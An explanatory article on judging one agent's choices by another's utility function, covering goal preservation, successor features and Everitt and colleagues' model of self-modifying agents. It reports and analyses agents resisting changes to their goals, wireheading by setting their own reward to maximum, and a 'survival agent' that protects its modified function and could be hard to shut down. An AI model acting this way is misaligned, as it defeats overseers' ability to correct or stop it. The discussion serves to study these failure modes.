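# Valuing the choices of an agent with a different utility function

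## The two jobs a utility function does

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It both ranks outcomes and determines what an agent does, because a rational agent takes the action with the highest utility on average. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a company, or a chess program. Usually one function does both jobs. But when an agent considers changing its own goals, builds a machine to act on its behalf, or has to predict someone who wants something else, one function ranks the results and another determines the choices that lead to them.

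The valuation utility, u, is the function used to judge an agent's choices, and the decision utility, w, is the function the agent maximises. The two-argument value function, V(u, w), is the expected value of u when an agent that maximises w makes the choices. Several authors use this function, in different notations, and it has no generally acknowledged originator. It matters most in the theory of artificial agents, since a machine might be able to rewrite its own goals.

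### Histories, beliefs and policies

In the standard model, an agent acts, the environment returns a percept (whatever the agent then observes), and the cycle repeats. In chess, the action is a move and the percept is the opponent's reply. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) builds its other definitions on this loop. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A belief gives the probability of each possible next percept, for any history and next action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, so a chess policy includes moves for games the agent will never play.

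Under that last definition, a policy takes the whole history as its input, so ordinary learning is different from a change of policy or of goals. A chess program that learns from its losses will answer the same position differently in its hundredth game than in its first because its history now includes ninety-nine more games, but its policy is the same. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, which on their definition follows one policy from start to finish.

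Utility is assigned to histories. In the same model, each step has a number between 0 and 1, and a history's utility is the sum of these numbers after a discount factor reduces the later ones. With a factor of 0.9, a 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the sum.

The agent rarely knows which history will follow from an action, so it averages utility over the possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. Arbital's *Utility function*, an online explainer, gives the example of an agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. A coin flip between chocolate and nothing has an expected utility of half of 8, or 4, so the agent would rather have vanilla for certain. But it would choose a 70% chance of chocolate over the vanilla, because that gamble has an expected utility of 5.6. The probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs, so it can maximise expected utility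 and still end up with nothing.

Doubling all three numbers, or adding 5 to each, would not change the agent's choices. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter, and here the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla. A utility of 8 has no meaning on its own, so it can't be compared with another agent's 5 without a common scale.

### Why one symbol is usually enough

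An agent that maximises expected utility can work out the expected utility of each of its policies and follow the best. The value of its situation is the maximum of E[u | π] over policies π, where E is the average under the agent's belief. The single u in this expression does both jobs, selecting the policy and scoring what the policy brings about.

The expected utility theorem gives a reason for this beyond simpler notation. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, summarises the theorem in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An agent must behave as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it so that it loses resources and gains nothing by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg. The theorem derives the utility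 function from the agent's preferences, so the function that describes the agent's choices also describes what counts as a good result for that agent.

A designer's point of view is different. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, moved the utility function out of the agent altogether. They describe an agent by a function f from what it has perceived to what it does. Running f in an environment E produces a sequence of states, which they call effects(f, E), and the value of the agent is the utility of that sequence:

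V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

They write that the function U "should be seen as external to the agent and its environment". U specifies the designer's problem. The agent may contain a copy of U but doesn't need to.

They illustrate this with a program that runs three procedures in order, taking 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Their answers have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the machine acts on the best answer it has by then. Half the time, the deadline falls between the second and the seventh second, when only the 0.2 answer is ready. Three times in ten it falls later, when the 0.5 answer is ready. The third procedure never finishes in time. The program's value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The designer uses this figure to judge the program, but the program doesn't need it to run.

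Russell and Subramanian had already separated the judge from the actor. Their actor can be any program, even an aimless one. The two-argument function covers a narrower case, in which the actor maximises some function w, and an observer who knows w and the actor's belief can work out what it will do.

Psychologists also use the term decision utility, but they contrast it with experienced utility instead of valuation utility. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) defines decision utility as the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, and experienced utility as how pleasant or painful the outcome feels. It gives the example of a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he has no preference between the toasters, and they have equal decision utility for him despite their different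 experienced utility. Valuation utility, by contrast, need not be a feeling. A parent can judge a will by what happens to the children after the parent's death, when the parent will feel nothing. The two distinctions coincide only if somebody decides that felt experience is the right standard for judging outcomes, and the paper treats that as a separate value judgment that fits some human outcomes and not others.

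### The Gandhi pill

*Preference stability*, an article on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a case in which somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and he knows what the pill does. He expects that if he took it, he would murder people and more people would die. He regards this as bad, so he refuses.

Gandhi uses the wishes he would have after taking the pill to predict what he would do, and the wishes he has now to judge it. Writing the argument down properly therefore requires a separate symbol for each set of wishes.

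Suppose Gandhi's present utility function subtracts one point for every murder, and the pill would replace it with a function that adds one. If he refuses the pill, he will kill nobody. If he takes it, he will kill ten people. His present function scores these two futures at 0 and −10, while the new function scores them at 0 and +10. The claim "The new me will be satisfied" is true because the new function gives the murders +10. The claim "The new me will do what I now want" depends on his present function, which gives them −10, so that claim is false.

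People do confuse these two jobs. In one online argument about a machine that exists only to make paperclips, a commenter called the machine's original function F0 and a possible replacement F1. The commenter granted that F0 gives the action "change F0 to F1" a very low score, but said that F1 probably gives it quite a high one. The commenter thought a machine that understood its own code would look over the available functions and install whichever yielded the most utility. The commenter argued that humans don't do this because they can't examine themselves nearly as well, couldn't change their utility functions even if they wanted to, and have an extra goal of never changing them, which a machine might lack.

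The reply in that exchange was that the machine is trying to make paperclips, not collect utility, and it will make fewer if it turns into something that wants something else. It needs no extra goal to avoid that change. The reply looks decisive, and the arithmetic of utility scales makes it stronger. Multiplying Gandhi's post-pill function by a million would not change how he behaves after taking the pill, but it would raise the "satisfaction" on offer from ten to ten million. An agent that chose the function with the largest number would be choosing between arbitrary units, and would do best with one that gives an enormous score to everything.

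The mistake is more understandable when a goal does refer to something inside the agent. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", the robot doesn't need to play chess, because it can run a small subroutine that increments the register. That trick is worthless if the utility function refers to games actually won. Similarly, a person who values contentment for its own sake could have a good reason to take a pill that makes contentment easy, but they would still be judging the pill by their present utility function.

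Gandhi's refusal also depends on the circumstances. erratio, a LessWrong contributor, imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing his other values, and supposes that only Gandhi can kill a researcher who is about to complete a dangerous AI. Taking the pill may then be the better choice if Gandhi's utility function counts all deaths in the world, but not if it counts only the deaths he causes. In both cases, Gandhi decides by predicting what he would do after taking the pill and judging the outcome by his current values.

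### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the best-known general claim of this kind, that almost any sufficiently capable machine would, like Gandhi, try to keep the goals it has. It argues that advanced AI systems of any design will share this and other "drives", which are tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

In the talk version, Omohundro starts from the fact that a system's changes to its own software last. A faster algorithm helps for the rest of the system's existence, so a capable system will want to improve itself. A careless edit that alters its goals also lasts, and could spoil everything that follows, judged by the system's present standards. The system therefore has reason to study its own workings before changing them, and to state its goals explicitly so that later versions still serve them when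 making further edits. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than failing to achieve it.

He sums up the conclusion as "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility", and not some other one. This is a tautology if "your utility" means the same thing both times. It is a real claim if the first refers to the valuation utility and the second to the decision utility. The claim is then that, of all the successors an agent could leave in charge, the one that maximises u does best by the standard of u. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives a mild example. A robot built to win chess games would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

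Omohundro allows exceptions, which he says in the talk arise because a utility function has to be physically stored somewhere. A peculiar function might reward the time during which the stored function equals zero, and an agent would maximise it by overwriting the stored function with zero. If a function takes up a lot of memory, it might be worth trimming parts that the system expects never to use. Omohundro credits the third exception to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might make itself want revenge even when revenge would harm it, and let its opponent see the change, so that the opponent leaves it alone.

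His 2013 essay adds the case of systems under duress. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might accept altered goals rather than be destroyed. Miller and Yampolskiy's *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* takes the strategic cases further and suggests that artificial general intelligences in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents.

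In each of these cases, the original utility function still ranks the options. It scores the vengeful successor higher because the opponent treats that successor differently. The defeated system compares a successor that keeps some of its goals with no successor at all. The cases only contradict the assumption that an unaltered successor is available and would do best.

Omohundro's argument also depends on the agent's prediction of who will make the choices after the change, which he leaves informal. If the chess robot switches to checkers but expects to keep choosing moves exactly as it does now, it sees nothing to lose. If it scores the future with whatever function it will hold by then, it may see a gain, especially if checkers is easier to win. In both cases the robot maximises something but has no reason to protect its goals. Everitt and colleagues, who later formalised the argument,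 concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

An agent also needs competence to preserve its goals. *Preference stability* points out that a less advanced agent might not understand which changes to its code lead to which outcomes. It would choose an improvement that left its goals intact if it could find one, but it may be unable to tell that improvement from the others.

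## Defining and computing the two-argument value function

An agent that compares possible successors needs to assign a value to each one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a paper on controlling artificial agents through reward functions, defines the quantities used to calculate this value. "Reward function" is the usual machine learning term for a utility function. V(R, π, h) is the expected reward, according to R, of an agent that follows the policy π from the history h onwards. The policy can be any policy, including one that does terribly according to R. V*(R, h) is the highest value that any policy achieves.

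The two-argument value function is the case where π is the best policy for some other function. Let π_w be a policy that maximises E[w | π]. Then

V(u, w) = E[u | π_w]

With u in both places, the formula gives V(u, u), which is Armstrong and O'Rourke's V*.

### The inequality and its assumptions

By the standard of u, no successor does better than one that maximises u:

V(u, w) = E[u | π_w] ≤ max over π of E[u | π] = V(u, u)

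The maximum on the right runs over every policy, including π_w, so the score of π_w can't be higher than the maximum. This proof is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation written in symbols, and it relies on four assumptions that are easy to overlook.

Both agents must have the same options. If the w-agent could do things that the u-agent can't, π_w might not be among the policies on the right. They must also share beliefs, because E stands for a single set of probabilities throughout the line. Finally, each must find the best policy for its own function, since a careless u-agent could easily do worse by u than a careful w-agent that wants something similar.

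The remaining assumption is that the world responds only to actions. Everitt and colleagues state a version of it, that the agent's percepts and utilities depend on what it does in the world and not on changes to its own program. They consider this reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. Omohundro's vengeful agent violates the assumption because its opponent responds to the new goal itself.

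### Three options and three agents

Suppose an agent will choose one of three options, A, B or C. Three utility functions score these options, in order, as u = (10, 6, 0), v = (6, 10, 0) and w = (0, 8, 12). An agent that maximises u picks A, one that maximises v picks B, and one that maximises w picks C. Scoring each of these choices with each utility function gives nine values.

| Judged by | u-agent chooses (A) | v-agent chooses (B) | w-agent chooses (C) |
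|---|---|---|---|
| u | V(u, u) = 10 | V(u, v) = 6 | V(u, w) = 0 |
| v | V(v, u) = 6 | V(v, v) = 10 | V(v, w) = 0 |
| w | V(w, u) = 0 | V(w, v) = 8 | V(w, w) = 12 |

Each row uses one utility function to value the agents' choices, and the largest number in each row is on the diagonal, as the inequality requires. The table isn't symmetric. For example, the w-agent would get 8 of a possible 12 if it handed control to the v-agent, while the v-agent would get nothing in the reverse case.

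The numbers in the table match the original utilities only because each agent picks a different option. If B were unavailable, the v-agent would pick A, and V(u, v) would rise from 6 to 10. The u-agent would then lose nothing by turning into a v-agent, even though the two functions differ as much as before. How much an agent loses by changing its goals therefore depends on the choices its successor will face.

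A u-agent that becomes a w-agent loses V(u, u) − V(u, w), measured in units of u. It loses 4 units if it becomes a v-agent and 10 if it becomes a w-agent, so it accepts the first change only for compensation worth more than 4 units, and the second only for more than 10. The compensation must increase u whichever option the successor picks, and the successor must be unable to undo it.

A threat can work in place of a payment. Suppose refusing to become a v-agent leads to C with probability q. Refusing is then worth 10 × (1 − q) and accepting is worth 6, so the u-agent accepts once q is above 40%. No such threat makes becoming a w-agent worthwhile, because the w-agent is certain to bring about C.

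### Scale, jumps and ties

V(u, w) is linear in its first argument. If somebody judges outcomes half by u and half by v, their value for a successor is the average of the two entries in its column. For the v-agent that is half of 6 plus half of 10, or 8. This works because a change of judge leaves the successor's behaviour alone. In symbols, for any numbers a and b,

V(au + bv, w) = aV(u, w) + bV(v, w)

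The second argument, w, behaves differently. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes nothing, since the w-agent still picks C. Multiplying it by −1 reverses the agent's preferences, so it picks A, which is about as good a choice as the u-agent could want.

A tiny change in the second argument can also change the value a lot. A successor that scores A at 5.001, B at 5 and C at 0 picks A, which is worth 10 by u. If its score for A drops to 4.999, it picks B, which is worth 6. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards determine policies in large language models, proves the general result. Wherever two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best action, so the optimal policy jumps. The proof also covers agents that choose at random among their best actions.

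By the successor's own utility function, the value of its best option barely changes, from 5.001 before the change to 5 after it. The value moves smoothly when the same utility function is used for both choosing and evaluating, and the jump appears only when the two functions differ. If the successor's function is close to u, the u-agent can lose only a little, because the successor switches only between options that u also scores about equally.

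If the successor assigns both A and B a utility of 5, V(u, w) has no definite value until we specify how the successor breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues break ties arbitrarily, which is harmless when the same function chooses and evaluates policies, because tied policies are then equally good. Here the u-agent gets 10 if the successor picks the option the u-agent prefers, 6 if it picks the other, and 8 on average if it tosses a coin. In the extreme case where the successor scores every option the same, its value to the u-agent is 10 under a best-case rule, 0 under a worst-case rule, and about 5.3 if it picks at random.

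The choice of rule affects whether V is linear in its first argument. In the earlier example, the successor ties A and B, and the judge who weights u and v equally scores each option at 8, so the successor is worth 8 to that judge whatever it does. Linearity therefore requires V(u, w) and V(v, w) to average 8. Under the best-case rule both are 10, so their average is 10, and under the worst-case rule the average is 6. Of these rules, only the random rule gives 8 and keeps V linear. However, its result depends on how the options are counted. If A comes in two versions that differ only in name, a random choice among the three tied options is worth about 8.7 to the u-agent, because A now comes up two times in three. A cautious agent may still prefer the worst-case rule and give up linearity.

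The diagonal entries of the table, 10, 10 and 12, can't be compared with one another because each is on its own scale, like Gandhi's scores before and after the pill. Rescaling every function so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1 doesn't help. All three diagonal entries become 1, but the result of comparing them still depends only on the convention used to set the scales.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post on LessWrong, describes the same difficulty in a single agent that is unsure which of two utility functions is its own. If the agent weights each function by its probability and adds them, the sum depends on the scale chosen for each function. Comparisons along a row of the table avoid this problem because the same utility function scores every entry. The 40% threshold from the threat doesn't depend on scale either. Doubling u would raise the loss from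 becoming a v-agent to 8 units but leave the threshold at 40%.

### Two passes through a decision tree

Most agents make a series of choices and learn something between them. A program can find V(u, w) for such an agent by working backwards twice from the possible endings.

The planning pass uses only w. Each complete history gets its w-score. For each shorter history h, the program considers every action a, averages the scores of the histories that might follow, and keeps the highest average:

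W(h) = max over a of E[W(hae)]

Here hae is the history h followed by the action a and the percept e. The program also records the action that achieved the maximum, and these actions make up the policy π_w.

The scoring pass uses u and doesn't maximise anything. Each complete history gets its u-score, and for each shorter history the program looks up the recorded action and averages over what might follow:

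U(h) = E[U(hae)], where a = π_w(h)

V(u, w) is the value of U before anything has happened. This pass takes less computation than planning because it follows only one action from each history.

A shortcut that carries only one number back through the tree gives a wrong answer. Suppose the agent first chooses between two doors, with outcomes scored as in the table. The left door leads to a choice between A and C, and the right door leads straight to B. The w-agent would pick C behind the left door. It scores C at 12 and B at 8, so it goes left, and V(u, w) = 0.

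Suppose a program works backwards once with u-scores and takes the maximum at each choice. Behind the left door it finds A, worth 10, so it returns 10. This is V(u, u), the value of an agent that wants what the judge wants.

A more careful program might use w for the choice behind the left door, score the resulting C as 0 by u, and carry that 0 back to the first choice. There it would compare 0 on the left with 6 on the right and return 6, the larger number. This is also wrong, because the w-agent doesn't choose doors by u. The 6 is the value by u when a u-agent picks the door, knowing that a w-agent will choose afterwards. An agent plans this way when it expects its own later choices to follow a different utility function.

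The program can do both passes in a single sweep if it carries two numbers, W and U, and maximises only W. It can't drop W after the last choice, because the w-agent needs W for the choice before it.

Approximation needs more care here than in ordinary planning. Histories in the model of Everitt and colleagues are infinite, so a program has to cut them off at some step. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps can change a history's total utility by less than 0.0003. An error of that size is negligible for V(w, w) but may not be for V(u, w), because it can change which of two options nearly tied under w is chosen, and the chosen option could be far worse under u than the other.

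### Scoring a stored policy again

Each new judge requires another scoring pass. Since V is linear in its first argument, we can avoid most of that work with a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) wanted a program trained on one task to do well at another in the same surroundings.

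They describe each step the agent takes by a list of features, such as which kind of object it has just picked up. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of these features, so a task is simply a list of weights. The successor features of a policy, written ψ, are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it follows that policy, with later steps discounted. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the policy's value:

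V(u, w) = ψ(π_w) · u

In this formula, u is the judge's list of weights. Barreto and colleagues store a separate ψ for each pair of state and first action, but the principle is the same.

One of the paper's illustrations is an agent that makes goods on a stable production line and sells them at changing prices. Ignoring discounting, suppose its policy produces 40 chairs and 10 tables. At 20 a chair and 100 a table, the output is worth 1,800. If the prices change to 30 and 50, the same output is worth 1,700, which we can calculate without running the factory again. This new value is V(u, w), where w uses the old prices and u the new ones. An agent that planned for the new prices might make more chairs and earn more, and its earnings would be V(u, u).

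Successor features obey the same kind of recursive equation as an ordinary value function, with the features in place of the reward, so existing learning algorithms can estimate them. In effect, the program runs the scoring pass once for each feature and applies the judge's utility function at the end. Barreto and colleagues built the method on Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often an agent will visit each state under a fixed policy. They acknowledge that the formula had appeared before under other names.

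*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) calls this re-scoring "generalized policy evaluation". It is usually used to find a good policy for a new task. In each state, the agent scores a library of old policies under the new reward and takes the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, apart from estimation errors. It can do better than all of them because it can draw on different policies in different states.

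One test of successor features used a simulation of four rooms, where an agent collected objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another agent that also reused old policies, and that second agent earned about twice as much as one using ordinary Q-learning.

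### Separating the task from the policy

Barreto and colleagues kept a separate set of successor features for each policy in the library. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, trained one neural network to cover a whole range of policies. They started from an existing device, the universal value function, which takes a task as an input and returns the best value achievable on it. They noticed that the input "plays two roles", since it determines both the task and the policy, and they split it in two:

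Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

This is the two-argument value function with different letters. Their w is the task that scores the behaviour, so it corresponds to u in V(u, w). Their z is the task for which the policy is optimal, which corresponds to the decision utility. s and a are the current state and the first action. When z equals w, the formula reduces to the universal value function, which covers only the diagonal of a table like the one above.

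Naming a policy by a task works because every fixed policy is optimal for some reward. Borsa and colleagues construct such a reward by giving nothing for following the policy and a penalty for departing from it. Everitt and colleagues use a similar trick with utility functions. The second argument of V can therefore stand for any fixed policy, even that of a program with no recognisable aim. But a function constructed this way only labels the policy and doesn't help predict what the program will do, because writing the function down requires already knowing that.

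A network of this kind has difficulty with the jumps described earlier, because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. That suits a universal value function, since the best achievable value changes smoothly with the task. But successor features jump wherever the best policy switches, and a network that smooths over the jump will describe a blend of two policies that no agent follows.

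### Recent versions

Research on these methods is now called zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent must handle a new reward with no further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) divides the field into direct methods, which learn the best value for each reward, and compositional methods, which first learn where a policy leads and add the reward afterwards. Successor features are compositional. A purely direct method gives only the diagonal values V(u, u), so it can't be used to compute V(u, w) when u and w differ.

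Di Ventura and colleagues call the main weakness of successor features "the curse of φ", after the usual symbol for the features. The method can only express rewards that are weighted sums of the features chosen at the start. If the factory's features count chairs and tables but not pollution, no set of weights can represent the preferences of a judge who cares about the river. The program can use the closest weighted sum, but the resulting error remains however well it has learned everything else. TD-JEPA, a method from 2026, reduces the problem by learning the features and the predictions together.

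Forward-backward representations avoid choosing features in advance. They predict which states the agent will visit, and split that prediction into two lists of numbers. The forward list F depends on the agent's situation and policy, and the backward list B depends on the state it might reach. A reward is summarised by averaging B over many states, each weighted by its reward, which gives a list z. For the best value under u, Di Ventura and colleagues give the formula F(z_u) · z_u. The same factorisation gives the value of a w-agent's policy to a u-judge:

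V(u, w) = F(z_w) · z_u

In theory this works for any bounded reward, but in practice the lists have limited length, so some error remains. Di Ventura and colleagues compared methods in a grid of four rooms with 104 states, small enough to compute every error exactly. The methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in where those errors came from.

All these methods score a policy in the surroundings for which the agent learned it. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) lets the surroundings change too. Its value function takes the reward and dynamics used to score the policy, and the reward and dynamics under which the policy was optimal. The dynamics are the probabilities that link actions to results, so the actor and the judge no longer have to share the same beliefs. For example, an owner might want to know how a robot that learned to drive on dry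 ground will do on ice.

The two-pass algorithm could compute that exactly, by planning with the dry-ground probabilities and scoring with the icy ones. The stored version is only approximate when the two sets of dynamics differ, because it uses the right ones for the first step and the old ones after that. Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. In a grid world with unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, their method reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a version of Borsa and colleagues' approach. Training with varied dynamics but a fixed reward gave 91.3%, so most of the improvement in that test came from learning about the dynamics.

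## Self-modifying agents: whose utility judges and whose policy acts

The methods for computing V(u, w) take the decision utility w as given, but an agent that can rewrite its own program chooses w for its later self. Everitt and colleagues modelled that choice to find out which agents would make it badly, and found that this depends on how the agent values an action. To value an action, the agent needs a utility function to score the future and a policy to predict it. For each, the designer can use either the agent's present version or the version it is about to install.

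### Actions with two parts

In the usual loop of actions and percepts, an action affects only the world. Everitt and colleagues give every action a second part, which sets the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. A chess program's action, for example, might combine a knight move with a choice of policy. To stay unchanged, the program selects its current policy again. The starting policy therefore chooses only the first action, which installs the policy that chooses the second action, and so on.

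The agent selects a policy by its name, which could be the text of a computer program, because selecting policies directly would lead to a paradox. A policy gives an action for every history, and histories contain every policy the agent has selected so far. If an action could contain any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name and the agent can't select them, but it is always possible to add a name for an optimal policy.

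In a variant of the model, the second part of the action sets the next utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function. For most purposes this is just an indirect way of changing the policy.

Self-modification in this sense doesn't require programming skill. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Both end up with a different policy. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each action will do to it, which a real rover might not, and they say later work should relax this assumption. They also let the agent make any change at any time. They exaggerate its access deliberately, because if an agent with unlimited access to its own program makes no harmful changes, a less capable agent has even fewer opportunities to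 make them.

### Three ways to value an action

Suppose an action a replaces the agent's utility function u with u′ and its policy π with π′. Q(ha) is the value of taking that action after the history h, and V_π(h) is the value of following π from h onwards. As usual, e is the next percept and γ is the discount factor. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by three formulas:

Hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[u′(hae) + γV_π(hae)]

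Ignorant: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γV_π(hae)]

Realistic: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γV_π′(hae)]

Each formula recursively adds the score of the next step to the discounted value of everything after it. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then, while the ignorant and realistic agents score every step with the function they have now. Only the realistic agent expects π′ to make the later choices, because the ignorant agent predicts that π will carry on as if the change had never happened. Research on planning makes a similar distinction between change-considering and change-ignoring planners.

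An agent is typically ignorant if its designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world. But an agent with an accurate model of its own program could also use the ignorant formula. It would know that a change will alter its behaviour, but wouldn't use that knowledge when valuing the change.

An example with three options, A, B and C, shows how the formulas differ. The agent's present utility function assigns them the utilities u = (10, 6, 0), and the agent could switch to w = (0, 8, 12) before choosing.

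| Agent | Value of keeping u | Value of changing to w | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | V(u, u) = 10 | V(u, w) = 0 | Refuses |
| Ignorant | V(u, u) = 10 | V(u, u) = 10 | Is indifferent |
| Hedonistic | V(u, u) = 10 | V(w, w) = 12 | Changes |

The realistic agent foresees that a w-agent will pick C, which is worthless by u. The ignorant agent expects to pick A whether or not it changes. If it happens to change, its successor picks C, and the agent gets 0 instead of the 10 it expected.

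The hedonistic agent plans to switch to w and then pick C, which scores 12. Its formula uses the new utility function to score the future but, oddly, the old policy π to predict it. This makes no difference here, since π is the plan the agent is considering now and already includes picking C after the switch. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result about hedonistic agents would still hold if they had used π′ in the hedonistic formula too.

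A more serious problem is that the hedonistic agent compares a 12 on one scale with a 10 on another. If we halve w to (0, 4, 6), the successor still picks C, but the hedonistic agent now compares 6 with 10 and declines the change. The model limits the utility of each step to 1, which stops the numbers from growing without end, but a hedonistic agent will still look for the function that gives the highest numbers within that limit.

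### The chess agent that gives itself full marks

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives a description of the game, along with a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether its move was legal and whether either player has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The interface has a bug, and the agent discovers a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens.

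A hedonistic agent types the command. Theorem 14 in the 2016 paper proves that installing this constant function at every step is optimal for any hedonistic agent. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can total more than 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), and the constant function reaches that total with certainty. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is 10, whereas an agent that expected to average 0.3 a step by playing chess would expect a total of 3. The proof works for any choice of world actions, so the result doesn't depend on how well the agent plays.

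Other policies can tie with this one. An agent that was certain of a full score at every step without the command would gain nothing from it. In chess this is almost impossible, because the agent would have to be winning all the time.

A hedonistic agent whose utility function always returns 1 has a reason to protect that function, even though the function rates all outcomes equally. If somebody restored the old function, it would determine the agent's future scores, and the agent would expect them to be lower. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent becomes a survival agent, which cares only about staying in operation to enjoy its scores and could be hard to stop. They also allow for milder cases in which the agent doesn't care whether anybody shuts it down, and they leave open what would lead to one or the other.

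An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command. Theorem 15 compares two policies that are identical except that at one point they install different successors. Each policy's ignorant value is calculated with every later action predicted from that policy, not from the successor it installs, so the two values are equal. The agent might therefore type the command, install a program that resigns every game, or leave itself unchanged.

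A realistic agent doesn't type it, because it predicts that a player who gets 1 for every move will win fewer games, and it scores those games with its current utility function.

These results rely on modification independence, the assumption that percepts and utilities don't depend on the changes an agent makes to itself. Designers could deliberately break this assumption with a utility function that punishes every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues preferred to avoid this because some changes are useful, such as one that makes the program faster while leaving its behaviour essentially the same. It may be hard to write a utility function that allows only useful changes.

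### Why every successor acts well

The realistic value function gives the expected total of the agent's original utility function, u₁, calculated with correct predictions of which policy will act. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by this same quantity, so they call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well. They also prove in Theorem 16 that if the starting policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy the agent later installs takes actions that are just as good by u₁ as those the starting policy would have taken.

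Each step of the proof supposes that the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would make a mistake after some possible percept. If the percept has a probability of 1%, the mistake loses 5 units of utility and the discount factor is 0.9, installing this successor lowers expected utility by 0.045. The agent could avoid this loss by taking the same world action and keeping the starting policy, so installing the flawed successor can't be optimal. The agent's beliefs give every percept some positive probability, so a perfect maximiser avoids even very unlikely flaws.

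But the successor only has to act well in situations that the agent's own actions can lead to, which is why the result holds "on-policy". If a chess program always opens with its king's pawn, its successor could play badly in games that begin with the queen's pawn without doing any harm, because those games will never happen.

Self-modification also can't help a perfect planner. For each history, we can list the world action that the agent would take after all its policy changes. This list is itself a policy, which an agent could follow from the start without modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that it has the same value as the original self-modifying policy. If the best such policy is also instructed to select itself again at every step, it becomes an optimal policy that never changes.

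Theorem 16 guarantees the quality of the agent's actions, but not that the goal stored in its memory stays the same. If a u-agent were certain that option B would never become available, it could turn itself into an agent that maximises v = (6, 10, 0) without violating the theorem, because both agents would pick A.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result, Proposition 4. He also describes policies that return both an action and the next policy, and he scores them with the agent's present utility function. He proves that the agent never changes its policy, assuming that the environment can't read or change the agent's program and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. A strictly better policy would have to beat the present one after some observation, but the present policy already makes the best choice after every observation.

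Hibbard's result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent modifies itself only when it sees a strict improvement. An ignorant agent that follows this rule never modifies itself, because it never sees any improvement. Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents too, so it can't distinguish an agent that understands the danger from one that happens to break ties safely. Hibbard shows that a safe optimal policy exists, while Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties, which makes it more useful for ruling out accidents.

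Under Proposition 4, an agent can still correct its beliefs while keeping its utility function, because Hibbard's framework already includes learning from history. Hibbard argues that an agent can't judge whether a new predictive model is better by looking forward, because it would have to use its existing model to do so. It has to look back and check which model fits its history.

### Testing the "if and only if"

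The abstract of the 2016 paper claims that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent is, in effect, realistic. Theorem 16 supports the "if" direction, assuming perfect optimisation and modification independence.

The "only if" is harder to defend as written. Theorems 14 and 15 show that the hedonistic and ignorant agents each have at least one optimal policy that can perform arbitrarily badly. They don't show that every optimal policy of these agents is harmful, and they don't cover every other design. An ignorant agent that uses Hibbard's rule for ties doesn't modify itself. A hedonistic agent is safe if the only other utility function it can adopt gives low scores, like the halved version of w. A utility function that penalized all self-modification would also protect an ignorant agent.

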